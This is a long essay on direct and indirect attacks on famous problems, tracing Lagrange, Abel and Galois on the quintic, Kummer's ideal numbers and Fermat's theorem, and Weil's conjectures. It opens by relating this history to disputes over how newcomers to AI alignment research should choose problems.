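# Indirect attacks on central problems in the history of mathematics and science

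## What counts as a direct or an indirect attack

Mathematicians and scientists have often solved famous problems by working on something else. Fermat's Last Theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. After others had tried to prove it for more than three centuries, Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s by working on a conjecture about elliptic curves, a family of cubic curves that play no part in Fermat's statement. There are enough such cases to raise the question of whether anyone should advise a beginner to work directly on a central problem.

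Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, tells students in *Does One Have to be a Genius to Do Maths?* (2007) that one has to "cut one's teeth" on the unglamorous parts of a field before one has any real chance at its famous problems. This is a point about training, and it does not imply the more surprising claim that the unglamorous work will itself contain the solution.

In AI alignment, some prominent researchers tell newcomers nearly the opposite. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. Developers shape a modern AI model's behaviour by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model until the scores are good, but what it learns may only resemble what they wanted. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the basic failure: a model does well on its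 training measure and then acts unsafely in a different setting, perhaps because the reward signal did not match the goal or because an adversary found a prompt that breaks it.

Alignment researchers use "the hard part" to mean the part that will decide success or failure, and they disagree about which part that is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* identifies it as supervision, because present techniques depend on people judging what a system does, and people will not reliably judge a system that outperforms them. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the difficulty is more technical than moral, because getting a very capable system to aim at anything in particular looks harder than choosing what it should aim at. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares worries especially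 about the moment when a system's abilities start to generalise widely but its good behaviour does not. John Wentworth's examples of hard parts, in *Principles for alignment agency projects* (2022), include "understand agency in general better" (agency being, roughly, having goals and acting on them) and finding out what goes on inside trained networks. Wentworth advises researchers to find such parts and tackle them directly.

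### Aim and method

A central problem is a question that people in a field widely regard as one of its most important, and that someone stated before anyone had solved it. A direct attack is work on the problem itself, in its own terms. An indirect attack is work on something else that ends up solving the problem, whether or not the researcher had that problem in mind.

A direct attack that fails is still a direct attack, but work on something else becomes an indirect attack only if it succeeds. Often nobody can tell in advance whether it will. In *Mathematical Problems*, the Paris lecture that set out a list of problems for the new century, Hilbert (1900) conceded that it is difficult and often impossible to judge a problem's value beforehand, because that value depends on what science gains from the problem. A student therefore can't simply follow an adviser's suggestion to "attack it indirectly",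 because the student has to choose a detour before anyone knows whether it will be useful.

An adviser can sensibly discuss a worker's aim and method, and it is important to keep them apart. The aim is what the worker hopes to solve, and the method is what the worker does today. For example, the alignment essay *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* says that Wiles proved the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture, which is about elliptic curves, "in order to prove Fermat's last theorem". His aim was always to prove Fermat, but most of his daily work was about curves. Nielsen, in *Principles of Effective Research*, points out that Wiles also kept publishing on other problems during those years, at a rather low rate, and argues that he would otherwise have lost contact with a whole research community and harmed his work on Fermat.

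Hilbert likewise recommended keeping a definite problem in mind while approaching it indirectly. When a problem resists, he said, the reason is frequently that we have not found the more general standpoint from which it appears as one link in a chain of related problems or, perhaps more often, that we have not yet properly solved some simpler problem. Either remedy takes the worker away from the original problem for a time. But Hilbert also warned that whoever looks for methods without a definite problem in mind "seeks for the most part in vain", a condition that admirers of undirected research tend to leave out.

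So "work on the hard part" is ambiguous. Wiles and Hilbert both comply with it as a rule about aims, but as a rule about method it would have kept Wiles at Fermat's equation. In alignment, whether an attack is direct also depends on how one states the problem. Everyone agrees on the one-line statement of Fermat's problem, but tsvibt, after about a decade of work on alignment, writes in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core* that no one is remotely close to knowing how to find a solution, and that newcomers cannot even read up on what the problems are, because there is no list. A general theory of agency is a step back from the plain statement of alignment. Wentworth would call it a direct attack on the hard part, while someone like Hilbert might call it a search for the more general standpoint. Both descriptions are fair, and the dispute over beginners is partly about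 which one to use.

Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, classified accidental discoveries in a similar way but with different criteria: whether the researcher was searching with a defined problem in mind, and which problem the discovery solved. One category includes Charles Goodyear, who had spent a decade looking for a way to make rubber withstand heat when a mixture of rubber and sulphur touched a hot stove. Another includes Wilhelm Röntgen, who had no particular problem to solve and was repeating and tinkering with another physicist's experiments when he noticed the glow that led to X-rays. A third includes Hans Christian Ørsted's observation that a compass needle moved whenever he switched a current on, because the problems it helped to solve, including the telegraph, came later.

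The grid is about surprise, however, which is different from indirectness. Goodyear's lucky accident happened during a direct attack. Ørsted's observation was not an attack on a central problem, direct or indirect, because nobody had yet posed the problem. Wiles's proof fits the grid badly because its detour through elliptic curves was deliberate. Yaqub's warning that aims are hard to determine still applies. For example, a sugar import company set up and paid for the research programme in which Constantin Fahlberg found the sweetener saccharin, although the programme's subject, the general properties of sugar, sounds like free inquiry.

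### Five ways a problem falls indirectly

The nearest thing to a direct attack is a reduction, a proof that solving problem B would also solve problem A. By 1986 mathematicians had shown that any counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would yield an elliptic curve that could not exist if the Taniyama–Shimura conjecture were true. From then on, they knew that proving enough of the conjecture would also prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

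A slower approach is to develop general theory first, building broad concepts until the particular problem follows from them. In 1949 André Weil published conjectures linking number theory to topology, the study of shape. According to McLarty's *The Rising Sea* (2003), Jean-Pierre Serre took on the project around 1953 and soon recruited Alexander Grothendieck, who with his coworkers turned Serre's concise tools into thousands of pages of general theory. Grothendieck compared this way of working to a sea that, in the translation on the online reference work nLab, advances in silence until it surrounds the resistant ground. The work was less aimless than this image suggests, since Weil had sketched a topological strategy for the proof at the outset.

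One can also solve the problem in a toy setting, meaning a simpler analogue, and carry the idea back. Hilbert rated this above generalisation and thought mathematicians used it almost always, though perhaps unconsciously. A recent example is work on the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting, then steered it towards another where two ideas looked likely to combine.

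Peripheral work, done with no intention of solving the central problem, may produce a tool that someone else uses on it. Yaqub retells a well-known case from 1943, in which investigators looked into an explosion that had exposed soldiers to mustard gas. They wanted to know whether an enemy bomb had caused the explosion, but found instead that the soldiers' white blood cell counts were dropping. This suggested that the gas, or something derived from it, might treat cancers in which the body makes too many of these cells. This is the only one of the five ways in which the tool can appear without anyone having the central problem in mind.

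A direct attack may fail but still produce useful tools. According to Hilbert, Fermat's equation led Ernst Kummer in the nineteenth century to invent ideal numbers, which restore unique factorisation in number systems where it otherwise fails. Kummer did not prove Fermat's theorem in general, but in 1900 Hilbert placed this law of factorisation, in its later generalised form, at the centre of modern number theory. Similarly, in physics, after people had failed to build a perpetual motion machine, others asked what relations must hold between the forces of nature if such a machine is impossible. This inverted question led to the law of conservation of energy.

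Some results of failed attacks are worth less than others. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude, told to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, had failed but had made progress on a related question. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control the errors in counts of primes. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. The full proof in November covers all the zeros and so made that bound obsolete. Any lasting value would have to be in the method of the August paper.

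### Four questions, and the trouble with remembered cases

Most of the famous cases mix several of these ways, so a single label, "direct" or "indirect", throws away a good deal. Four questions keep the parts separate:

1. Did the people who made the decisive tools have the problem in view?
2. Was the person who solved it aiming at it?
3. Did the solver devise the closing step for this problem, or did it come ready-made?
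4. What had head-on attempts yielded by then?

The answers can support opposing views of the same case. Suppose that people with no interest in the problem developed the tools, and that the solver then spent years devising a last step whose only purpose was to solve it. A defender of curiosity-driven research can correctly cite the answer to question 1, and a defender of direct work can correctly cite the answer to question 3. The answer to question 4 affects how to interpret the others. A detour is a reasonable choice for anyone after a century of direct attempts has produced nothing. But if nobody has made a serious direct attempt, the success of a detour is little evidence of whether a direct attack would have worked.

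Even with careful answers, the cases that people remember are a selected sample, and some of the stories are not quite true. Yaqub drew 118 examples from the papers of the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who collected stories of lucky discovery for decades and admitted that many of them were exaggerated, understated or simply legends. Merton wrote reminders in the margins to check them, but mostly never settled the matter. In the mustard gas story, the accident was not the beginning of the research. Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman, pharmacologists at Yale, had arranged for a lymphoma patient to receive a related compound in August 1942, more than a year before the explosion. Theirs was also war-gas research, so the case is still an example of peripheral work.

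True stories of successful indirect attacks also mislead, because of how the two kinds of attack are defined. Twenty fruitless years on Fermat's equation count as a failed attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody records twenty fruitless years on an obscure class of curves as a failed indirect attack on anything. Only the direct failures are counted, so indirect attacks look more successful than they were. Yaqub accordingly concludes that lucky discoveries do not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research over targeted research.

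Fame adds another bias. A problem that the first competent person can solve directly does not usually stay open long enough to become famous. The Riemann hypothesis is famous in large part because it has withstood direct attempts since 1859. Direct methods had already failed on many famous problems, so we should expect to find many indirect attacks on them, even if a direct attack is usually the better choice for a new problem.

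## The quintic equation and Kummer's work on Fermat's equation, 1770–1850

In the eighteenth century, one of the best-known open problems in algebra was to find a formula for the solutions, or roots, of quintics, which are equations of degree five. Italian mathematicians had found formulas for degrees three and four in the sixteenth century, and Girolamo Cardano published them in 1545. Like the school formula for quadratics, these compute the roots from the equation's coefficients by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and extracting square roots, cube roots and so on. Mathematicians call this solving an equation by radicals. For more than two centuries after Cardano, nobody could solve the general quintic, x⁵ + ax⁴ + bx³ + cx² + dx + e = 0, this way. The equation does have roots, and the question was whether a formula of this kind would produce them.

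### Lagrange's change of question

In 1770 Joseph-Louis Lagrange, then in Berlin, stopped looking for a formula for the quintic and asked why the formulas for equations of lower degree worked. His answer concerned permutations of the roots, the ways of rearranging them.

The equation x² − 6x + 5 = 0 has two roots, r and s. Its coefficients give their sum, 6, and their product, 5, neither of which changes if r and s trade places. Trading them flips the sign of r − s but leaves its square unchanged, so the coefficients determine the square: (r − s)² = 6² − 4 × 5 = 16. Hence r − s is 4 or −4, and combining this with r + s = 6 gives the roots 5 and 1. The quadratic formula needs a square root because r − s takes two values when the roots trade places, while its square takes only one.

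Lagrange found that the old methods for solving cubics and quartics all worked by using an expression in the roots that satisfies an easier equation. For a cubic with roots r, s and u, let t = r + ωs + ω²u, where ω is a complex number, other than 1, whose cube is 1. The six permutations of the roots give t six values, but cycling the roots only multiplies t by ω or ω², which leaves t³ unchanged. So t³ takes just two values and solves a quadratic, and a square root followed by a cube root gives t. For a quartic with roots r, s, u and v, the expression rs + uv takes only three values under all 24 permutations, so it solves a cubic. When Lagrange tried the same construction on the quintic, he got an auxiliary equation of degree six, which is harder than the quintic itself.

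In 1799 Paolo Ruffini, an Italian physician and mathematician, argued that no formula for the quintic exists, but his proof had a gap and few people followed it. In 1821 the Norwegian Niels Henrik Abel, still at school, thought he had found the formula. Ferdinand Degen, a mathematician in Copenhagen, asked him to try it on a numerical example, and Abel discovered his mistake. Degen also suggested that elliptic integrals would be a more promising subject. In 1824 Abel proved that no such formula exists, and his work on elliptic functions became at least as famous.

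### Why no formula exists

Abel's proof begins by supposing that a formula for solving the quintic exists. He showed that one could then rewrite the formula so that every radical in it is built from the five roots and some fixed roots of 1 using the four operations of arithmetic. Ruffini had assumed this without proof. Because of this result, permuting the roots has a definite effect on each radical.

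The rest of the proof is shorter in a later arrangement than in Abel's own. Let R be an innermost radical, so that some power Rⁿ comes directly from the coefficients. No permutation of the roots changes Rⁿ, so a permutation can at most multiply R by an n-th root of 1. If we apply a permutation A, then another, B, then undo A, then undo B, the multipliers cancel and R is unchanged. When there are five roots, every rotation of three of them (first to second, second to third, third to first) is such a combination, in which A and B are also rotations of three roots. These rotations therefore leave R unchanged. The same reasoning applies to each successive radical until it covers the whole formula. But the formula has to equal a root, and some of the rotations move that root, which is a contradiction. The argument fails for four roots because the same combinations can only swap the roots in two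 pairs, which is why Cardano could have a formula for the quartic.

Abel's theorem is about the general quintic. Some particular quintics, such as x⁵ = 2, are easy to solve by radicals. Évariste Galois, a French student, found the test for whether an equation of any degree can be solved this way. He attached to each equation the permutations of its roots that keep every true relation between them true. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the roots √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Swapping √2 with −√2 keeps all such relations true, and so does swapping √3 with −√3. But swapping √2 with √3 would turn the true statement (√2)² = 2 into the false statement (√3)² = 2. Only four of the 24 permutations meet the condition: the two allowed swaps, both together, and leaving every root in place. Galois called such a collection a group.

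An equation has a solution by radicals exactly when one can shrink its group, step by step, to the single do-nothing permutation. Each step must divide the group's size by a prime number, and the smaller group must be normal in the larger one (it stays the same when the larger group relabels the roots). In the example, the group shrinks from four permutations to two to one, and each halving corresponds to a square root. The general quintic has a group of 120 permutations. One can halve it to 60, but the only smaller normal group within those 60 is the do-nothing permutation alone, and the process stops because 60 is not prime. The Paris Academy rejected Galois's memoir in 1831, he died after a duel the next year, and Joseph Liouville published his work only in 1846.

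The four questions from the previous section have fairly clear answers here. Lagrange, Ruffini, Abel and Galois all developed their tools to study the solution of equations, and Abel devised the last step of his proof specifically for the quintic. Earlier direct attempts had yielded nothing for degree five, but Lagrange could analyze the known formulas for degrees three and four. The attack was therefore direct in its aim but indirect in its method, because it went through easier equations that had already been solved, much as Hilbert later recommended. As with perpetual motion, the solution also came from asking why the goal, here a general formula in radicals, was impossible. Group theory, which mathematicians and physicists now use on questions unrelated to equations, came largely from this attack, so it is not an example of what undirected research can produce.

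### Fermat's equation before Kummer

In the late 1630s, Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a copy of Diophantus's *Arithmetica* that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2, and that the margin was too small for his proof. The claim only needs to be proved for n = 4 and for odd primes, because a solution for n = 15, for example, is also a solution for n = 3 (x¹⁵ is the cube of x⁵). Fermat proved the case n = 4 himself, and Leonhard Euler proved n = 3, though with a flaw that others could repair. Dirichlet and Legendre proved n = 5 in 1825, and Gabriel Lamé proved n = 7 in 1839 (Cox 1993, *Introduction to Fermat's Last Theorem*). Two centuries of direct work had settled four of the necessary exponents, each with its own argument. Euler had already remarked that his proofs for 3 and 4 were too different to suggest a general one.

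Sophie Germain, who had taught herself number theory from the books of Legendre and Gauss, tried hardest to do better. She showed that if p and 2p + 1 are both prime, then any solution with exponent p must include a number divisible by p. By extending the method, she excluded the other kind of solution, in which p divides none of the three numbers, for every prime below 197. According to Corry's *On the History of Fermat's Last Theorem* (2007), Legendre wrote to her in 1819 that he now expected her approach to be fruitless and that she would do better to work on something else. Her approach did not lead to a full proof, but Legendre later published part of her work, and her division of the problem into two cases remained standard until the 1980s.

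Corry thinks that Germain concentrated on Fermat's theorem partly because she had no place in the institutions where leading mathematicians discussed which problems were worth working on. Gauss, for example, told a friend in 1816 that the theorem interested him little, since he could easily write down many similar statements that nobody could prove or disprove. He also expected that, if his number theory could be extended far enough, the theorem would be one of its less interesting corollaries. This is an early prediction that a general theory would solve the problem.

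### Lamé's proof and the number 23

On 1 March 1847 Lamé told the Paris Academy that he had a way to prove the theorem for all exponents. It began by breaking up the left-hand side of the equation. Let p be an odd prime and let ζ be a complex number, other than 1, whose p-th power is 1. Then

x^p + y^p = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y) … (x + ζ^(p−1)y).

The factors belong to the cyclotomic integers, a system larger than the whole numbers, which consists of every number one can make from whole numbers and ζ by adding, subtracting and multiplying.

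If Fermat's equation has a solution, the product of these factors is a p-th power. When two ordinary whole numbers have no common factor and their product is a square, each must be a square, as with 4 × 9 = 36. This is true because a whole number breaks into primes in only one way, a property called unique factorisation. Lamé wanted to reason the same way about his factors, so that he could use one solution to build ever smaller ones without end, which is impossible in whole numbers.

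But unique factorisation can fail in larger number systems. In the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 21 is both 3 × 7 and (4 + √−5)(4 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Lamé's inference then fails too. The product (2 + √−5)(2 − √−5) is 9, a square, and its two factors have no common factor except ±1, yet neither is a square in this system. Liouville, who had suggested the factorisation to Lamé, was among those who doubted the proof. On 24 May he read the Academy a letter from Ernst Kummer, a mathematician in Breslau, who had published a paper in 1844 showing that unique factorisation does not hold in general for cyclotomic integers.

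Unique factorisation holds for every prime p up to 19 but fails at p = 23, as the prime 47 shows. The norm of a cyclotomic integer is the whole number obtained by multiplying it by every version of itself in which ζ is replaced with ζ², ζ³ and so on. If factorisation were unique for p = 23, then 47, being 2 × 23 + 1, would split into 22 factors of norm 47. But a number of norm 47 would also give whole numbers u and v with u² + 23v² = 188. Trying v = 0, 1 and 2 leaves 188, 165 and 96, none of which is a square, and any larger v is too big. So no number of norm 47 exists, and factorisation is not unique for p = 23.

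### Ideal numbers and regular primes

Kummer had a remedy as well as the counterexample. Lemmermeyer's *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* explains the idea behind it. If a prime such as 47 had a proper factor, one could easily test whether that factor divides a given cyclotomic integer by replacing ζ with a certain whole number and checking whether 47 divides the result. Kummer noticed that one can still carry out the test when the factor does not exist, so he used the test to define an "ideal" prime factor.

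For p = 23, one whole number that can replace ζ is 2, because 2²³ leaves remainder 1 on division by 47. Substituting 2 in 1 + ζ + ζ² + ζ³ + ζ⁵ gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 32 = 47, so this number contains the corresponding ideal factor of 47, whereas 1 + ζ does not, because the substitution gives 3, which is not divisible by 47. Kummer needed a more elaborate version of this test to handle repeated factors and other primes, but with it every cyclotomic integer has exactly one factorisation into ideal primes. He compared ideal numbers to the hypothetical radicals of chemistry, which exist only in combination.

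This does not yet repair Lamé's argument, which needed x + ζy to be the p-th power of an actual number. Unique factorisation into ideal primes shows only, after some care over common factors, that it is the p-th power of an ideal one. Kummer sorted the ideal numbers into finitely many classes. The number of classes, called the class number h, is 1 when all ideal numbers are actual, and it is 3 for p = 23. For any ideal number, the smallest positive exponent that gives an actual power divides h. Here the p-th power is actual, so that exponent must be 1 or p. If p does not divide h, the exponent must be 1, so the ideal number is itself actual and Lamé's inference holds.

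Mathematicians now call a prime regular if it does not divide its class number, and in 1847 Kummer proved Fermat's theorem for all regular primes. Lamé's proof fails for 23, but Kummer's covers it, because the class number of 23 is 3, which 23 does not divide. Class numbers are laborious to compute, but Kummer found that he could test regularity with the Bernoulli numbers instead. These are the coefficients Bₙ in the series x/(eˣ − 1) = ΣBₙxⁿ/n!, and those with even index begin B₂ = 1/6, B₄ = −1/30, B₆ = 1/42. A prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄ and so on, up to Bₚ₋₃.

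For p = 37 there are seventeen numerators to check, and 37 divides the sixteenth, that of B₃₂. Ignoring its sign, this numerator is 7,709,321,041,217 = 37 × 208,360,028,141. The class number for 37 is 37, so an ideal number may become actual only at the thirty-seventh power, and the argument cannot get from x + ζy to the 37th power of an actual number. The method therefore cannot rule out a solution for this exponent, though one need not exist.

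Corry (2007) recounts in *Number crunching vs. number theory* that the only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67. In 1857 Kummer gave further conditions that covered all three, and so proved Fermat's last theorem for every exponent under 100, apart from some gaps that the American mathematician Harry Vandiver filled in the 1920s. Edwards (1975) notes in *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes* that the theory of ideal numbers also contained a serious flaw that went uncorrected for ten years.

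### What Kummer was trying to do

Edwards came to think that Fermat's Last Theorem was not Kummer's main interest. The usual story, which Hilbert told in 1900, is that Kummer invented ideal numbers to prove it. Edwards also questioned a more dramatic version, told by the mathematician Kurt Hensel in 1910, in which Kummer had first produced a false proof much like Lamé's. Edwards (1977) printed the full text of a paper that Kummer submitted and then withdrew in 1844, in *Postscript to "The background of Kummer's proof"*. Kummer did make a mistake at that time, which Carl Jacobi pointed out to him, but it concerned the splitting of primes like 47, not Fermat's equation.

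The rival candidate is the search for higher reciprocity laws. Quadratic reciprocity, of which Gauss gave eight proofs, connects two questions about a pair of odd primes: whether the first leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by the second, and whether the second does when divided by the first. Answering either question answers the other. Gauss and Jacobi had found similar laws for cubes and fourth powers, and Kummer wanted them for p-th powers, which meant working with p-th roots of 1. His tool fitted Fermat's equation because Lamé's factorisation uses the same numbers.

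Several kinds of evidence suggest that reciprocity, more than Fermat's theorem, motivated Kummer's ideal numbers. Kummer took his notation from Jacobi, and Lemmermeyer traces the test that defines an ideal prime to substitutions in Jacobi's lectures of 1836–37. When Kummer announced ideal numbers, he listed their uses as the theory of roots of 1, power residues (the subject of reciprocity) and forms of higher degree, and did not mention Fermat. He published only two fairly short papers applying them to Fermat's theorem, but a long series on reciprocity between 1844 and 1859. He also called Fermat's theorem "a curiosity in number theory" and reciprocity "the principal subject and the pinnacle" of the number theory of his day, in the translation used in Varma's *Kummer, Regular Primes, and Fermat's Last Theorem*. The last remark is slightly weaker evidence, because his work on reciprocity was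 then going better than his work on Fermat.

Some evidence suggests that Fermat's equation did motivate Kummer. He told Liouville in a letter of 28 April 1847 that the applications to Fermat had occupied him "for a long time", in the English version given in the University of Oxford's *The Quest for Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Leopold Kronecker, his pupil and closest friend, later named Fermat's theorem as his main motivation, and Kummer had published a short note on a special case in 1837. But on 2 April 1847 he told Kronecker that his proof for regular primes was only three days old, and that he had just taken up "this old equation again". By then Liouville had written to Dirichlet, a friend of Kummer's, to ask about unique factorisation in connection with Lamé's attempt. Lemmermeyer thinks that Kummer had probably seen this letter, and concludes that Fermat played no decisive part in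 his work before it, although he must have looked at the problem now and then. On this reading, which seems the fairest, Kummer developed his theory for reciprocity, knew that it might have another use, and applied it to Fermat's equation when Lamé's failure drew his attention to the problem.

The answers to the four questions are more mixed for Fermat's equation than for the quintic. Fermat's problem was only a minor concern for Kummer when he created ideal numbers, but he was aiming at it when he found his partial solution. He already had ideal numbers by then, but Fermat's equation required a new step, the condition on class numbers. Direct attempts had produced proofs for a handful of exponents, Germain's theorem, and a wrong proof that led to the use of ideal numbers on the problem within a month.

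Fermat's problem may not have been the central one. Corry argues that it stayed at the margin of number theory for most of its history, and that few leading mathematicians gave it sustained work. He concedes that some may have tried hard and published nothing because they failed, and he finds this objection difficult to refute. Still, the central problem for Gauss and Kummer was reciprocity. Kummer attacked it directly, though his work was an indirect route to Fermat's problem.

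Algebraic number theory, the study of number systems like Kummer's, grew mainly out of a direct attack on reciprocity, and Fermat's equation was one of its early applications. In 1871 Richard Dedekind replaced each ideal number by the set of all the actual numbers that it divides. For the ideal factor of 47 above, that is the set of cyclotomic integers that pass the test with ζ replaced by 2. He called such a set an ideal, and the notion spread in this form throughout algebra. Kronecker worked out another version. Galois's ideas eventually entered the subject too. Kummer had to work around the lack of a general theory of finite number systems. Galois had already begun one, but nobody in Germany had read it. *The Way to the Proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* (Frey, 2009) states Kummer's criterion entirely in terms of Galois groups.

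Direct work on Fermat's equation did not go much further. Kummer at first supposed that there are infinitely many regular primes, but could not prove it. In 1915 a Danish student, Kaj Løchte Jensen, proved that there are infinitely many irregular ones. By 1976 mathematicians had used computers to check every exponent up to 100,000, but Edwards, quoted by Corry, remarked that nobody had shown that any of the known conditions for the theorem held for infinitely many primes. The complete proof came in the 1990s, through elliptic curves.

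## The Weil conjectures, 1949–1974: general theory and Deligne's last step

Kummer's test for ideal factors works with remainders on division by a prime. Later number theorists studied whole equations in this way and asked how many solutions they have. By the middle of the twentieth century this had become a central problem, and Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues built a vast general theory to solve it. The theory solved most of the problem, and Pierre Deligne solved the rest in 1973 using an idea from another part of mathematics.

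The numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a number system if, after every addition or multiplication, one keeps only the remainder on division by 5. In this system 3 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 4 = 2. One can also divide by any number except 0, because each has a reciprocal (2 × 3 = 1, for example). Mathematicians call such a finite system a finite field, and there is one for every power of a prime. The field of 25 elements consists of the numbers a + b√2, where a and b come from the field of five. √2 is a new number, because the only squares in the field of five are 0, 1 and 4.

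An equation has only finitely many solutions in a finite field, so one can count them. Consider y² = x³ + x + 1 over the field of five elements. As x runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the right-hand side takes the values 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4. Since 1 and 4 have two square roots each and 3 has none, there are 8 solutions. Geometers add one "point at infinity" to complete the curve, which makes 9 points.

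A rough guess would have been 6, since about half the values of x give two values of y, making about five solutions, plus the point at infinity. In general, the number of points over a field of q elements is q + 1 minus an error term, which here is −3. In the 1930s Helmut Hasse proved that for elliptic curves, including this one, the absolute value of the error term is at most 2√q, which is about 4.47 for q = 5.

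Milne's *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (2015) sketches a proof of Hasse's bound that uses the Frobenius map, which raises each coordinate of a point to the power q. The map fixes exactly the points with coordinates in the field of q elements. One can add points on an elliptic curve, so any whole numbers m and n give a map that sends a point P to m times P minus n times its Frobenius image. For the curve above, the degree of this map (roughly, how many points it sends to each point) is m² + 3mn + 5n². A degree cannot be negative, so 3² ≤ 4 × 5. The same argument shows that, for any elliptic curve, the square of the error term is at most 4q. Weil, Grothendieck and Deligne all needed a substitute for the fact that a degree cannot be negative.

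### Zeta functions over finite fields

The same equation has more solutions in larger fields. The curve above has 27 points over the field of 25 elements and 108 over the field of 125. Its zeta function packs all these counts, N₁, N₂, N₃ and so on, into one series:

Z(T) = exp(N₁T + N₂T²/2 + N₃T³/3 + …).

For this curve the series adds up to something short:

Z(T) = (1 + 3T + 5T²) / ((1 − T)(1 − 5T)).

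The numerator factors as (1 − αT)(1 − βT), where α and β are (−3 ± √−11)/2. The number of points over the field of 5ⁿ elements is then 5ⁿ + 1 − αⁿ − βⁿ, so the count of 9 determines all the others. Both α and β have absolute value √5, which is equivalent to Hasse's bound.

Substituting 5⁻ˢ for T gives a function that closely resembles Riemann's zeta function. Both are products, Riemann's with one factor for each prime and this one with one factor for each point of the curve, suitably grouped. Because α and β have absolute value √5, its zeros all lie where the real part of s is 1/2, as Riemann had predicted for his own function. Curves over finite fields gave mathematicians a simpler setting in which to study the Riemann hypothesis, and a short new proof in this setting led to the proof of Riemann's original hypothesis in November 2026.

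### Weil's proof for curves

Over the complex numbers, the equation of a curve defines a surface, and the number of holes in the surface is the curve's genus, g. An elliptic curve has genus 1. For genus g, the numerator of the zeta function has 2g factors instead of two, and under the Riemann hypothesis for the curve, the error term is at most 2g√q.

In April 1940, in a three-page note, André Weil announced a proof for every genus. He was then in a French military prison for failing to report for duty. He had not proved the note's main lemma, but he published anyway because, he later wrote, "who could be sure of a tomorrow?" The next year he found a more elementary proof, which Milne gives in a modern form.

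The proof uses the surface whose points are pairs of points of the curve C. The diagonal is the curve on this surface made up of the pairs (P, P), and the graph of the Frobenius map F is the curve made up of the pairs (P, F(P)). The two curves meet exactly where F(P) = P, which is at the points to be counted, so the count is the number of their intersections.

Guido Castelnuovo had proved in 1906 that the "defect" of a curve on such a surface is never negative. The defect is twice the product of the numbers of times the curve meets a horizontal and a vertical copy of C, minus the curve's intersection number with itself. Defects behave like squared lengths. Just as the dot product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, the number of intersections of two curves cannot differ from its expected value by more than the square root of the product of their defects. For the diagonal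 and the Frobenius graph, the expected value is q + 1 and the defects are 2g and 2gq, so the error is at most √(2g × 2gq) = 2g√q.

Weil found the inequality in a treatise by Francesco Severi. He recognised that a number he needed was one Severi had shown to be non-negative. But the Italian geometers had worked over the complex numbers, and nobody had a full theory of intersections over finite fields. Weil rewrote the foundations of algebraic geometry to get one, in a book he completed in 1944. He published the detailed proof in 1948. He was attacking the problem directly, and he built the general theory because his proof required it.

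The theory turned out to be unnecessary for the bound. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov, a Soviet mathematician, found an elementary proof for curves of the form y² = f(x), and Enrico Bombieri soon extended the method to all curves. Stepanov constructs a nonzero polynomial that vanishes at every solution to a high multiplicity M, as (x − 2)³ vanishes at 2 to multiplicity 3. A polynomial cannot have more zeros, counted with multiplicity, than its degree, so if there are N solutions, N × M is at most the degree. A polynomial of low enough degree therefore gives a good upper bound on N.

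To find the polynomial, Stepanov treats its coefficients as unknowns and writes down the conditions they must meet. High multiplicity would normally require a separate set of conditions at every solution, which is too many. But every element of a field of q elements satisfies x^q = x, so at the solutions one can replace many high powers of x with low ones. A modest number of linear equations then covers all the solutions at once. When there are more unknown coefficients than equations, some choice of coefficients, not all zero, satisfies them, although one still has to check that the resulting polynomial is not identically zero. Taking M to be about √q gives N ≤ q + C√q, where the constant C does not depend on q.

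A lower bound follows from an upper bound on a companion curve. In the field of five elements 2 is not a square, so each x for which x³ + x + 1 is not zero gives two solutions either to y² = x³ + x + 1 or to 2y² = x³ + x + 1. The first curve has 9 points and the second has 3, for a total of 12, or twice 6. Because the total is fixed, neither curve can have many fewer than 6 points unless the other has many more. The value of C does not matter, because the bound also holds over every larger field. If some α had absolute value greater than √q, its powers would eventually outgrow any constant multiple of the powers of √q.

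Stepanov's proof of the bound needed neither intersections on a surface nor new foundations. Weil's long detour was still useful for a second result that his 1940 note had promised, a conjecture of Emil Artin about functions similar to the zeta function. Serre told Milne in 2015 that none of the elementary proofs of the bound gives this result, and that the only way to prove it is through the kind of theory Weil began.

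### The conjectures of 1949

Weil next counted solutions of equations in more variables, in which each term is a constant times the m-th power of one variable. He computed their zeta functions exactly and found a formula for the degree of the one complicated factor in each. Pierre Dolbeault told him that this degree is also a Betti number of the shape that the equation defines over the complex numbers. Betti numbers count the independent holes of a shape in each dimension. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1. The curve y² = x³ + x + 1 defines a torus over the complex numbers, and the three factors of its zeta function, 1 − T, 1 + 3T + 5T² and 1 − 5T, have degrees 1, 2 and 1.

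On this evidence Weil made four conjectures in 1949 about smooth projective varieties. A variety is a shape defined by polynomial equations. "Smooth" means that it has no sharp points, and "projective" that it includes its points at infinity. For a variety of dimension d over a field of q elements, he conjectured:

1. Rationality: the zeta function is a quotient of polynomials with integer coefficients, P₁P₃…P₂d₋₁ divided by P₀P₂…P₂d.
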